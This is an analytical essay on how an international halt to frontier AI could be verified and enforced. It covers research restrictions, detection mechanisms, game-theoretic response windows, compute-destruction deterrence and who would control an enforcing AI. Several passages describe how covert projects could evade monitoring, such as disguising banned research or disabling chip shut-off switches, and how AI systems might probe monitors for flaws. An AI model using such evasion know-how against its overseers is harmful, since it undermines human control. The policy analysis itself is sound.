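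Funding the inspectors every year for decades could be difficult. Under the draft, the members of the Executive Council fund the regular budget and must agree on it, so either the US or China could block the inspectorate's funding without leaving the agreement. A legislature looking for savings would see an agency that had found nothing for years, and could not easily tell whether nobody was cheating or the inspectors had become worse at detecting it. Their skills might well decline, since experience of very large training runs would fade during a halt and later inspectors would never have seen one.

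Past treaties give mixed guidance. The IAEA monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, with over 1,400 cameras, more than half a century after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, so governments can sustain inspections for a long time. But the uranium needed for a bomb has not fallen by two-thirds each year, as the computing power needed to train an AI model of a given ability might. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles had no end date, but the right to inspect ran out after 13 years, and the US withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of violations.

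Requests for exceptions would probably grow as the fear that led to the halt faded. The draft already lets the inspectorate's director-general exempt work such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety testing, even above the main cap. Many of these requests would be reasonable. A hospital that wanted a better diagnostic model could name patients who would benefit, while an inspector who objected could point only to a danger that had not yet occurred. Companies that wanted to offer video services would ask for faster connections between pods, but those connections would also make hidden training easier.

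The voting rules would make it easier to loosen the regime than to tighten it. An exemption stands unless the US or China vetoes it. If the director-general lowers a cap in an emergency, the change lapses after 30 days unless both governments approve it. A government that wanted looser limits on its own companies could therefore let exemptions accumulate and withhold approval for lower caps. It would help to reverse these defaults, so that caps fall on a fixed schedule unless both governments vote to hold them, and exemptions expire unless both vote to renew them.

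## Monitoring research and the people who do it

A halt that controlled only chips would eventually stop working as methods improved, because lowering the cap on training runs would help only until the cap reached what home computers can do. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research too, although they think this is normally a bad idea.

Steady progress would give the regime some warning, but a sudden jump on the scale of the transformer might give almost none. An approach that didn't use deep learning (the training of large neural networks, which is behind today's AI) could be worse, because it would probably need far less computing power and chip inspectors might never notice it.

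Research restrictions would also protect the inspections themselves, for example by stopping work on ways to train large models over slow links between chips.

### What the restrictions would cover

The draft divides restricted research into banned work and controlled work. Controlled work may continue if governments monitor and report on it. An international office, the Research Controls division, would decide what belongs in each category. The restrictions would cover better ways to train general-purpose AI, training spread across many small sites, and better AI chips. Medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and similar applications would stay unrestricted. Members also could not fund, teach, host or publish banned work, which would stop a company from splitting a project between countries. Each government would give researchers a secure way to report banned discoveries made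 by accident.

The boundary would be hard to draw, since a trick that makes medical models cheaper to train will often make general ones cheaper too. Scher and colleagues hope the restrictions will do little damage outside AI, but accept that they may have to be fairly broad within it.

Scher (2026) examines how governments could check that others were obeying restrictions on AI research in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*. He guesses that criminal penalties, stigma and the loss of investment would cut work on frontier AI to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level, but calls this speculative. If progress were proportional to effort, a threefold improvement that used to take one year would take ten years at the upper figure and 100 years at the lower. But a smaller field would duplicate less work, so progress might fall by less than effort. If progress followed the square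 root of effort, the same improvement would take about three years at the upper figure and ten at the lower.

### What makes research visible

Checking compliance is easier if researchers need computing power to test their ideas and if few people can advance the frontier.

Inspectors who enforced only the chip rules could miss much AI research, because it takes little computing power. Scher cites Peter Barnett, one of his co-authors on the draft, who analyzed the innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of them had taken fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop, or about 10²¹ FLOP. Owners would have to register only clusters at least twice that size, and training would require permission only at ten times that much compute.

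Larger experiments are easier to detect, and researchers often need them. People in the industry report that many ideas that work in small tests fail in big ones, and Scher cites a finding that the benefit of several of the most important innovations depends on the scale of training. A covert group with a few chips might therefore collect many promising methods without knowing which ones would work at larger scale.

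The number of people to watch depends on how much skill dangerous work requires. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, perhaps only hundreds of them critical. The head of one Amazon laboratory said he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a frontier model. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions know the basics. Governments could interview 5,000 people regularly. They could also find these researchers other jobs, as the International Science and Technology Center did starting in 1994 for Soviet nuclear researchers who might otherwise have sold their skills.

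### Scher's 28 mechanisms

Scher imagines a verification authority, perhaps staffed by several member states, whose inspectors would look for secret state projects, violations at known companies that mostly obey the law, and rogue academics with few resources. He lists 28 mechanisms, though some are not yet ready to use and some may prove undesirable.

Eight of them are for detecting covert projects. Whistleblowers could reveal that a project exists, and Scher would offer them money, anonymity and asylum for their families. The payments would follow the model of an American financial regulator's scheme that has paid informants over $2 billion since 2010. Intelligence agencies could watch known experts for signs such as unusual hiring or chip rentals. They could also search for groups nobody suspects, but this is harder because AI research leaves fewer physical traces than a weapons programme.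 Inspectors could interview researchers and officials, perhaps with someone from the home government present. Lie detector tests might help inspectors decide whom to investigate further, but scientists have not shown that the tests are reliable.

International search warrants could uncover notes and experiment logs, which researchers find hard to work without. Scher points to the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which members have no right to refuse a short-notice inspection, although nobody has yet demanded one. A similar rule would remove the veto over inspections that the draft agreement gives the United States and China. Undercover officers could pose as recruiters for a secret project and catch researchers who were willing to join. Leaders could also announce that banned research is a serious offence even when a superior orders it, which might encourage an engineer in a secret project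 to report the project.

Another 12 mechanisms apply to organisations that have declared themselves, such as today's AI companies:

| Mechanism | What it could reveal or prevent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI review of code, documents and experiment logs | New training methods, without exposing trade secrets | Staff might fool the AI or withhold files |
| Resident auditors | Banned projects inside the company | More intrusive than checking records |
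| Monitoring software on work devices | Banned work on those devices | Staff can use other devices |
| Secure offices without personal devices | Attempts to evade the monitoring software | Heavy burden on staff |
| Records available on request | Gaps between recorded work and released products | Weaker evidence than auditors provide |
| Compliance statements from several employees | Violations that one signatory refuses to cover up | Little use against skilled conspirators |
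| Registration of controlled projects in advance | Plans likely to stray into banned work | Hard to predict where research will lead |
| Review before publication | Banned results, before they spread | Ends open sharing in the riskiest fields |
| Teaching researchers the rules | Accidental violations | Detects nothing by itself |
| Tests of new models | Unexplained gains in ability | Tests are unreliable and miss secret models |
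| Monitoring of chip-design software | Work on better AI chips | Matters only if chip research is restricted |
| Monitoring of chip factories | Chips that perform better than allowed | Matters only if chip research is restricted |

Five more measures apply to chips that inspectors already monitor. Inspectors could review the code for each training run to see whether it used a new method, and check the training data for banned improvements. They could look for signs of experiments in the chips' power and memory use. They could also scan what people ask AI models and what the models answer, or allow the chips to run only approved models. Scher thinks code review is especially valuable, because a covert group with a small cluster would want to borrow a large one to scale up its discoveries.

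The last three would limit what a covert project could start with. Governments could stop anyone from building AI that can do AI research, stop existing systems of that kind from spreading, and keep today's unpublished methods and data secret.

Seventeen of the 28 mechanisms apply only to organisations or chips that the authorities already know about, so the length of the list is somewhat misleading. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem. He expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the best means of finding them, and both existed long before AI. He also warns that governments could misuse some of the mechanisms to suppress political opponents or legitimate science.

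### When AI systems do the research

Scher expects that by the time an agreement took effect, AI systems would be doing a large share of AI research, perhaps all of it. The shortage of experts would then offer little protection. Anyone with the weights of a capable model could run as many AI researchers as their chips would support, without having to pay them or move their families abroad. Interviews, lie detectors and undercover recruiters might still catch the people in charge, but a project would need far fewer people.

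AI systems doing research would still need computing power, but a hidden data centre could run both them and their experiments. Smaller models might even do useful research on consumer hardware.

Reading everything an AI writes raises fewer legal and moral objections than reading everything a person writes. Many companies already scan their models' conversations for prohibited uses. But users can disguise banned research as permitted work, and an operator would find it hard to prove to foreign inspectors that the scanning covered everything. Restricting chips to approved models is another option, but its closest precedent, the copy protection on films and music, has a poor record. Neither measure would affect chips that inspectors had failed to find.

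A halt would be safer if no AI capable of AI research existed. Scher suggests that an agreement might limit computer code to 5 per cent of a new model's training data and require the model to score poorly on tests of AI research. But these rules would come too late if companies had already built such AI when the halt began. The regime would then have to stop the model weights from spreading, and Scher doubts that corporate security could keep out a determined government.

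### Research in public view

*AI 2040* takes almost the opposite approach. Under its policy of Total Research Transparency, companies continue their research, but nearly all their code, experiments and documents are open to the public. American and Chinese monitors make sure the companies' data centres log everything. Anyone can buy computing time there and run experiments on the latest models. The weights, some of the training data and a few technical settings stay secret, even from the researchers.

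To keep the weights from leaking, the data centres send out only about a megabyte of data per second. At that rate, a one-terabyte model could still get out in under 12 days, but everything that leaves also goes into a public record, so a thief would have to disguise the weights as something else.

Outside scientists could see a dangerous method while a company was still testing it, and argue for a ban. Companies would have less reason to race for better algorithms, because their rivals could copy them at once. Anyone who trained a secret loyalty into a model would leave evidence. But companies might avoid safety tests that could embarrass them, knowing they couldn't hide the results.

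A covert project could read all of this too. The AI Futures Project guesses, very roughly, that 67 per cent of algorithmic progress would leak. It puts the figure at 47 per cent if researchers worked inside a secure site and only edited reports came out, because they would still carry ideas home in their heads. Reducing it to 14 per cent would mean taking away much of their personal freedom, by keeping them on site with no way to send information out.

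The AI Futures Project accepts the leaks because it fears bad regulation more than covert projects. That makes sense for a plan in which companies keep building more capable AI and somebody has to judge each new system. Under a full halt, there would be fewer systems to judge, so publishing new methods would have less benefit but could help a covert project just as much.

A critic commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement wanted far more secrecy. Only researchers with security clearance would learn advanced methods, passing them on would be a serious crime, and Chinese officials would be constantly present in American laboratories, as American officials would be in Chinese ones. The critic argued that AI has advanced largely because researchers shared their discoveries freely. A member of the project replied that such limits on speech would probably make the public worse at judging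 AI risks. Another participant pointed out that if researchers found a very efficient route to superintelligence, the two governments most able to exploit it would both have it, and each could use it without the other knowing.

*Total research transparency would be nice* (2026) appeared in Planned Obsolescence, the newsletter of Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier AI. It accepts that transparency would make safety rules much easier to write and enforce. METR had recently questioned AI companies about the risk of losing control of their systems, and had to justify each question in advance. The companies could redact what they shared, and for months only a small group at METR could see all the answers. A friend compared this to checking a building's security by asking whether anyone knew of unlocked doors, instead of asking for the blueprints.

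Cotra doubts that governments will adopt the policy, because it would destroy some of the world's most valuable trade secrets and much of the American lead over China. She expects something more limited, based on outside auditors. Auditing is METR's own line of work, but she acknowledges that it would give the public less assurance than the policy would. She doesn't discuss what a covert project would gain.

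### The "born secret" rule

The US has tried to control ideas about nuclear weapons since the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The Act makes information about their design secret by default, even if a private citizen works it out, unless officials release it. People call such information "born secret".

In 1979, The Progressive, a political magazine, planned to publish Howard Morland's article "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It". Morland had no security clearance and had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren blocked publication, first temporarily and then by a preliminary injunction. Time's *A judge uses "prior restraint"* reports that he acknowledged that wrongly ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe press freedom, but thought that wrongly ruling for it could "pave the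 way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

The injunction delayed the article by about eight months, and readers could presumably infer from the lawsuit that Morland was roughly right. After other newspapers published the information, the government dropped the case and the magazine ran the article that November, as Middle Tennessee State University's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* recounts. The Supreme Court therefore never decided whether the rule violates the right to free speech.

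*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) predicts that a similar law on AI research would face the same challenge. American courts presume that blocking speech in advance is unconstitutional, so the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. That could be harder for a paper on efficient training than for a bomb design, because any harm from the paper might come years later and depend on what other people did with the idea. If a court struck the law down, the US might be unable to keep a promise to restrict research, even if China could enforce the same restriction at home.

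Secrecy has worked better when few people knew the secret. Before the 1946 Act, physicists who feared a German bomb agreed among themselves to withhold some results, including one showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists got that measurement wrong and relied instead on heavy water, which they could never get enough of.

Mark and Scher suggest that nuclear secrecy may have helped limit the spread of the bomb. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and there have been no widely publicised reports of a terrorist group acquiring one. But secrecy has never been the only barrier, because a bomb also takes scarce material and tacit knowledge. If an AI method needed only a text file and a few ordinary chips, there would be almost no barrier to its spread other than secrecy.

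### When ordinary hardware is enough

If somebody published a way to build dangerous AI on a home computer, counting chips and interviewing top researchers would no longer be enough. Anyone able to follow the instructions could be a threat, so inspectors would have to watch the general public.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if physicists had discovered an easy way to set off a nuclear explosion using glass, metal and an electric current. If billions of people were able to do it, somebody would. He hypothesises that at some level of technology such a discovery would almost certainly devastate civilisation, unless governments had become far better at preventive policing and global cooperation.

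Bostrom sketches a "high-tech panopticon" for such a world. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI interprets the recordings as they arrive and alerts a human officer to anything suspicious. The officer can then question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom calculates that if the system cost about $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone would take less than 1 per cent of world output, or about $1.1 trillion a year for the population of 2019. The price is an assumption about what might soon be possible, and he does not recommend building the system immediately.

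The tags would work less well against AI development than against some other dangers. A camera might recognise somebody assembling a bomb, but a person training a model looks like anyone else at a laptop, so the software would have to interpret what was on every screen. If it wrongly flagged each person only once in ten years, officers would still face over two million false alarms a day. Processing eight billion video feeds would also take a vast number of chips, which the regime would have to guard.

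The loss of liberty would be enormous. Scientists, journalists, dissidents and people who thought the halt was a mistake could no longer explore ideas in private. A government could use the recordings to find its opponents before they organised, which would make it very hard to remove. Bostrom himself warned that such a system risked "turnkey totalitarianism", even if its builders meant well. He suggested requiring several independent parties to agree before anyone could use the data. That would work only while they remained independent, and the same problem arises with whoever holds an enforcing AI. The tags might also fail to stop a covert state project, since a government running one would be unlikely to let foreign officers watch its engineers.

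Scher and colleagues propose much narrower measures and concede that governments could abuse even these. They argue that the present course is more dangerous, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. This is a reasonable defence of tracking chips and interviewing several thousand specialists, but a much weaker defence of putting a camera on everybody, which could concentrate power just as badly. Scher and colleagues want to restrict research early partly so that home computers never become dangerous. If home computers did become dangerous, governments would have to choose between mass surveillance and giving up the halt.

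## Responding to a secret restart in time

Finding a covert project is useful only if somebody can still stop it. Inspectors or spies have to notice the project, governments have to agree that the evidence is good enough, and then somebody has to act. If these steps take nine months but the project can be stopped only in its first eight, the response will come too late.

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, estimates how long this response window might be and how it changes during a pause. Gan models a pause much like the one in *AI 2040*, in which two rival countries stop improving their AI but keep installing chips.

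### How long a follower needs to catch up

In Gan's scenario, one country, the leader, is six months ahead of another, the follower. Both agree to pause development and continue only their safety research. The follower then secretly resumes development while the leader stays paused. Gan assumes that the leader can respond effectively until the follower reaches the level of AI capability at which the leader paused.

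The follower advances through its own research and by copying what the leader has already worked out. Copying is fast while there is a lot to copy and slows as the gap closes. If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, the time it needs to catch up is:

T* = (1/d) × ln(1 + dG/a)

T* is the catch-up time in months, and ln is the natural logarithm. G is the capability gap when the cheating starts, on a scale from 0 (AI that automates machine learning engineering) to 1 (AI that surpasses human scientists in every field). Each month, the follower's own research moves it a distance a along that scale, and copying closes a share d of the remaining gap.

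Gan's model assumes, rather than derives, that a follower six months behind would need about 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. The figure is a judgment from the AI Futures Project, and the formula reproduces it only if copying at first contributes about four times as much as the follower's own research and d is about 0.13.

Better security would lengthen the window. In Gan's full model, halving the rate of copying adds about three months to the catch-up time, while slowing the follower's own research by a quarter adds one and a half months. *AI 2040*'s policy of publishing nearly all research would presumably shorten the window.

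The full model also assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research. The gap between the countries stays the same during the pause, but a follower that starts cheating later has more chips. Its catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 months after two. If inspectors took ten months to find a covert project, they would find one begun at the start of the pause before the follower caught up, but not one begun a year later.

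The response window, w, is the catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to prepare its response. In the main example, Gan sets the preparation time to zero.

### When cheating stops being worthwhile

In Gan's model, a leader that discovers cheating restarts its own development. A follower that cheats therefore gets either an unanswered lead or an open race. Gan scores the outcomes in arbitrary units: 3.2 for an unanswered lead, 2.5 if both countries comply, 1.0 for an open race, and 0.6 for a country that keeps waiting while its rival advances.

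For monitoring to deter the follower, it must satisfy:

m ≥ x/w

Here m is the monthly rate at which monitoring would uncover an active covert project. The temptation to break out, x, is ln[(3.2 − 1.0)/(2.5 − 1.0)], or about 0.383. With a 12-month window, m must be at least 0.032, so inspectors must take at most 31 months on average to find a project.

Both countries must also consent to the monitoring. Each gains 1.5 units by cooperating instead of racing, and Gan sets the cost of monitoring at 27 units for each finding per month. Neither country will therefore accept an m above 1.5/27, or about 0.056, at which inspectors would take 18 months on average to find a secret restart. At that rate, deterrence works only if the window is at least 6.89 months. The follower's window shrinks to that length 18.9 months into the pause, and after that the agreement is no longer worth its cost.

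| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Average time to a finding needed for deterrence | Shortest average time both countries will pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 31 months | 18 months |
| 6 | 10.25 | 27 months | 18 months |
| 12 | 8.61 | 22 months | 18 months |
| 18 | 7.10 | 19 months | 18 months |
| 24 | 5.74 | 15 months | 18 months |

Monitoring can deter cheating even when the average finding would come too late, because the follower only has to face enough risk to make the gamble unattractive. At the start of the pause, a 32 per cent chance of timely detection is enough. Cheating is worth 3.2 units if it is not detected in time and 1.0 if it is, so its expected value at those odds is 2.5 units, the same as complying.

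If the follower cheats anyway, it succeeds 68 per cent of the time. This is a serious weakness for a halt whose advocates think one success could kill everyone. Reducing the chance of success to 10 per cent at the start would take six times as much monitoring as deterrence requires, and three and a half times as much as either country would pay for. Even with the most monitoring they would pay for, a breakout on the first day would succeed about half the time.

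If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation would be worthwhile until month 31.8 instead of month 18.9. By then, the planned three-year pause would be too close to its end for a new covert project to catch up in time. If the agreement obliged the follower to match the leader's safety research, cooperation would be safer and so worth more to both countries, and it would remain worthwhile until month 25.5. If the leader needed two months to prepare its response, cooperation would be worthwhile only until month 10.9. If monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement would not be worth starting. The pause in *AI 2040* lasts five years rather than three.

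More closely matched rivals have less time to respond to a secret restart. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months without copying anything. At Gan's original monitoring cost, such a pair could not sustain an agreement.

### What the dates depend on

All these dates come from a single working paper. Gan had no evidence to guide his assumptions about how much the countries value survival and control, and he warns that the results are not estimates of how long a treaty would last.

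He also assumes that the leader loses its position once the follower passes its frozen frontier, but his own simulation casts doubt on this. If the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out the full three years, the follower gets ahead. But the leader then restarts with far more research capacity and reaches the top of the scale first, in month 39.6. Breaking out therefore benefits the follower only if it can use a temporary lead, perhaps by disabling the leader's data centres.

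A bigger difficulty for a halt is that the model's response to a secret restart is another AI race. Gan assumes a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe if both countries race when he sets the payoffs, but the chance is 80 per cent in the development scenario he simulates. At 80 per cent, the leader would do better to wait than to join the race, so its threat to restart would not be believable. Safety research would make the threat believable after 6.1 months, and the agreement would then be worthwhile only until month 10.4. Governments that agreed to a halt because they feared a race would have particular trouble threatening to start one. They would need a way to stop the covert project without resuming development themselves.

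### If chips stop accumulating, or the halt is imposed

The window in Gan's model shrinks because compute keeps growing. If the stock of chips and the methods for using them stayed the same, a follower would need as long to catch up in the tenth year as in the first. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would allow the stock to grow, because factories could keep making AI chips as long as inspectors can track them.

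Better methods would shorten the window, much as extra chips do. Compute in Gan's model grows fourfold each year, so methods that improved threefold a year would shorten the window almost as quickly. If methods improved only 1.3-fold a year, they would take more than five years to shorten it as much as one year of Gan's compute growth.

Destroying chips would lengthen the window. If research speed depends on compute as Gan assumes, a follower that lost 99 per cent of its chips would do its own research a tenth as fast. The constant-speed formula then gives a catch-up time of about 28 months instead of 12. The real time would probably be longer, because the formula assumes that the follower needs no chips to copy the leader's work. But a leader that had lost its own chips could not respond by restarting development. Scher and colleagues think the extra time is not clearly worth giving up all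 the useful work that AI chips do.

If a country outside the agreement restarted openly, the time it needed to build a data centre would roughly determine how long members had to respond. According to Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, the fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale site is 12 months, but one developer finished a frontier data centre in about four. Finke therefore recommends that members give four months' notice before withdrawing, so that they can stay ahead of an outsider that has bought enough chips to compete. Scher and colleagues would require 12 months' notice, during which the departing state would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. Neither rule would help against a government that cheated without withdrawing, or that already had a finished data centre.

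If somebody imposed the halt by force, nobody would ask the losers whether the monitoring was worth its cost. The limit would instead be how much the holder of the enforcing AI could spend on inspectors, spies and troops, and how long its own supporters would put up with this. Deterrence would still matter, because the losers could cheat. The chance of timely detection needed to deter them is:

*(value of breaking out − value of complying) ÷ (value of breaking out − value after detection)*

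With Gan's numbers, the required chance of detection is 0.7/2.2, or 32 per cent. A conqueror could threaten something worse than a race, and if detection left the cheat with nothing, the required chance would fall to 22 per cent. But people who had lost their AI industry by force would probably also get less out of complying. If they valued compliance at 1.5 units instead of 2.5, the required chance would rise to 53 per cent, even with the harsher punishment. These numbers are only illustrative, but they suggest that harsh punishment could easily fail to make up for the resentment that an imposed halt would cause.

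### Dry tinder

Tom Davidson thinks the window could become far shorter than Gan's model implies. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, he compares *AI 2040*'s plan to stopping a fire outside a city and then filling the city with wooden buildings. The plan would hold back software progress from about 2030 while companies kept building data centres. He estimates that the world would have about 100 times as much compute by 2033 and 10,000 times as much by 2040. If the agreement then collapsed, all of that compute would be available for a race.

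The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would therefore take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Gan assumes that a tenfold increase in compute makes research only about three times faster, so the same explosion would take about five weeks in 2033 and four days in 2040. Either way, governments used to arguing over inspections for months would have almost no time to respond.

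Published algorithms that governments had banned as too dangerous would add to the risk, because a cheat could immediately use them all. More countries and companies would also have enough chips to attempt a restart, and each might go first for fear that another would.

How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI development would have been without the plan. Davidson points out that if an intelligence explosion already had a 99 per cent chance of killing everyone, making it 100 times faster could hardly make things worse. But if a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented an explosion, and the risk of extinction was 10 per cent, the plan could greatly increase that risk.

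He leans towards the opposite approach, at least at first, of stopping chip production and letting software improve slowly. Governments could allow more chips later if needed, but they would find it very hard to persuade people to destroy data centres they had come to depend on. The main drawback is that software progress may be harder to make safe. With plenty of compute, developers can use large models that reason in readable text, but getting the same ability from fewer chips may require models that reason in a form people cannot read. Covert projects could also steal new methods more easily than new chips. A full halt would avoid this choice by stopping both kinds of progress, provided it actually stopped companies from building more data centres.

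### Mutually Assured Compute Destruction

*AI 2040* proposes Mutually Assured Compute Destruction to solve the dry tinder problem. The US would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, where China could easily attack them, and China would put its own in Canada, within easy reach of the US. Each country's chips would also stop working unless they kept receiving encrypted permission from the other country. If either country broke the agreement, its rival would withhold permission and destroy the data centres. Unlike mutual assured AI malfunction, which relies on weaknesses that data centres already have, this plan would deliberately create new ones.

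The rival would have to notice the violation very quickly. If an intelligence explosion took only a few days, the cheat might finish it, or copy the new weights to a safe place, before the rival bombed it. Davidson worries that the cheat could use millions of expert-level AIs to look for flaws in the monitoring system. He therefore proposes training AI systems everywhere to refuse such work, although he admits that people trying to improve the monitoring would need to look for the same flaws.

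The attack would also have to succeed. A cheating country could secretly disable the shut-off mechanism in its chips and fly in troops to defend its data centres. Davidson suggests banning each country's forces from the area around its data centres. He sees no such fix for the problem of a third power. If Europe caught up, it might put some of its data centres within reach of the US and others within reach of China. Neither country could then stop Europe on its own, and China and Europe could cheat together.

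Davidson worries most that the wronged country might choose not to attack. Suppose the US cheated. If China destroyed the American data centres, it would expect to lose its own in return, while the US might already have saved its new weights elsewhere. China would also end up further behind. Under the plan, it would have a little over half as much compute as the US by 2040, but only a tenth as many of the chips that each country would keep in storage, safe from attack. The fear of retaliation that makes nuclear deterrence work would, in this case, discourage China from punishing the violation.

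The plan would let the rival destroy the cheat's chip factories and robots as well as its data centres, because the cheat could otherwise use them to rebuild its computing power quickly. By then, these factories and robots might make up most of the economy. It would be normal for a president to hesitate for a few days before destroying them, but the president could lose everything by waiting.

Friedman objects that Canada and Mongolia have their own interests and would bargain over sovereignty and security guarantees. He also doubts that making data centres vulnerable would necessarily make the situation stable. His doubt seems fair, since a country that expected to lose its data centres anyway might attack first. Another critic of the AI Futures Project's plan complains that it describes the stalemate in detail but has almost nothing on how the two governments would make decisions together.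 They would need a procedure for this whenever the evidence of cheating was unclear.

### From a complaint to an air strike

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues has a procedure for suspected violations, with responses that range from a request for an explanation to military force:

| Response | Who can start it | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Formal complaint | Any member | Acknowledgement within 36 hours, explanation within 5 days |
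| Challenge inspection | The US and China together | Access within 24 hours |
| Extra monitoring or surrender of chips | The US and China together | None |
| Trade sanctions, asset restrictions and visa bans | Individual states, or all members if the US and China call for them | None |
| Appeal to the UN Security Council | Any member | None |
| Sabotage, seizure of chips or military strikes | Any member with credible evidence | Review afterwards |

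The draft calls the use of force a "Protective Action" and treats it as a last resort, though a member can skip the earlier steps in an emergency. The attacker must publicly state its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It may not annex territory or try to replace the government, and it must stop once the threat is gone. The other members promise not to retaliate. States that never joined or have withdrawn remain legitimate targets if they try to build superintelligence.

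The explanation and the inspection alone could take six days, and agreeing on what the inspectors found would take longer. That would be fast enough for a window of several months like those in Gan's model, but a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could exceed the cap on training compute in one to three days, depending on the arithmetic the chips used. One run just over the cap would probably not be a catastrophe, and repeating the Grok 4 run on those chips with 2025 methods would take about 500 times as long as reaching the cap. If Davidson is right about 2040, however, an intelligence explosion could be over before the suspect's explanation was due.

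The procedure would work best against smaller countries. The US and China can each block an inspection or a finding that they broke the rules. If one suspected the other, it would soon have to choose between imposing its own sanctions and attacking a nuclear power. The council reviews attacks afterwards, but the attacker could presumably block any finding against itself. Either country would also find it hard to keep a promise not to retaliate after missiles had landed in Nevada or Inner Mongolia.

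Scher and colleagues mention two gentler ways to stop a country's chips. The US and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's clusters, or they could build new chips that need regular approval from several countries to keep running. Regular approval seems much better, because governments could restore it if the suspicion proved wrong.

### False alarms

Gan assumes that every finding is true, but real monitoring would produce mistakes. Because covert projects are presumably rare, even quite accurate monitoring would mostly flag innocent sites. Suppose intelligence agencies examined 1,000 suspicious buildings in one country, one of which hid a covert project, and judged each building correctly 95 per cent of the time. They would probably flag the real project, but also about 50 innocent buildings. The draft agreement's 20 challenge inspections per country each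 year would not be enough to check them all.

The harm from a false alarm depends on how governments respond. An unnecessary inspection wastes a few days and may expose some secrets. If governments responded to every alarm by restarting AI development, as in Gan's model, a single false alarm could end the halt. If each of the two countries had one false alarm every five years on average, the chance of a three-year pause without any would be about 30 per cent.

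Governments make mistakes even when they have plenty of time, as American intelligence agencies did about Iraq's weapons. Evidence about AI could be harder to interpret, because a permitted training run and a forbidden one can look alike from outside. A third party might also fake signs of a violation to start a conflict between the US and China.

Waiting for better evidence would reduce false alarms but use up the time available to respond. Davidson suggests that as the stock of compute grows, governments could program highly reliable AI systems to bomb data centres when they detect a violation, without human approval. The threat would then stay credible even if a president were frightened or undecided. But a software error could destroy much of the world economy, and the system would contradict Trump and Xi's reported understanding that humans must take part in such decisions.

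A safer approach would be to match the severity of the response to the strength of the evidence. Governments could suspend a suspected site's chips for a week on fairly weak evidence, since a mistake would do little harm, and require much stronger evidence before bombing it. Suspension works only for chips that governments can already switch off remotely. A covert project would avoid using such chips, so governments would have to find it and then decide whether they were sure enough to attack.

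## Who would hold the enforcing AI and who could check them

The holder of an enforcing AI would make decisions like these with a tool that nobody else had. It would keep advanced AI to search for hidden chips, sift intelligence and perhaps direct attacks, while forbidding everyone else to build anything similar. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues mostly avoids this inequality because everyone could keep using existing models. A group that imposed a halt through a pivotal act could not avoid it, because the act would require an AI well ahead of all the others.

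The holder might also have to keep improving its AI. If methods improved threefold a year, the hypothetical covert project with 10,000 H100s could match Grok 4 about 27 months into a halt. An enforcing AI that had stayed at that level would then be no more capable than the covert project's, though the holder would presumably have far more chips to run it on. To stay ahead, the holder would have to do the research that the halt forbids. Most of the evidence that this was necessary would come from the holder's own spies and AI, so a holder who wanted a stronger system for other reasons could exaggerate the threat, and outsiders would find it hard to disprove.

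A regime could reduce the danger by using only narrow AI, such as software that reads satellite images or traces shipments but cannot make plans or do research. That would probably be enough for much of the chip tracking, but it might fail against a covert project that used more general AI to help it hide.

### Critch and Yudkowsky on who should have the power

In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), Critch agrees that humanity should be able to destroy computer hardware in an emergency, for example if an AI has leaked onto the internet or a country is developing one recklessly. But he objects to AI developers planning to build that capability themselves. He argues that before a company has general AI, it will probably have other surprising capabilities that it can demonstrate to influential outsiders. Those outsiders can then help regulate the technology, so the company doesn't have to stop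 everyone else by force at the last minute.

One commenter replied that people who talk about pivotal acts are picturing a world in which most organisations aren't worried about extinction. The commenter argued that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan", and that telling these people a shutdown is the UN's job doesn't help if they can't persuade the UN to care.

Yudkowsky made a similar point in the comments on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. He asked who would run Critch's pulse emitters, whether the plan included AI drones to kill political leaders who resisted, and who would control the drones. He also asked whether anyone could be sure that the resulting "world dictatorship" would stay friendly to its citizens. He had chosen "burn all GPUs" as his own example to be frank about how frightening such plans are. He thought Critch's alternative sounded less frightening mainly because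 it was vaguer.

Critch gives good reasons to keep the power away from developers, but he does not settle who should have it. Yudkowsky's questions are fair, but they apply at least as much to a laboratory that burned the GPUs on its own.

### Five possible holders

| Holder | Ability to act | Legitimacy | Chance of abuse | When leaders change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Fast, but has no police or army | Very low | High, because a few executives decide | New owners or a new chief executive take over without a public vote |
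| One state | Fast, with spies and troops | Some at home, little abroad | High, because it already has the means of coercion | The next leader inherits the AI |
| Rival states together | Slow, because each can block the other | Moderate | Lower between the rivals, higher towards everyone else | One new leader can paralyse the arrangement |
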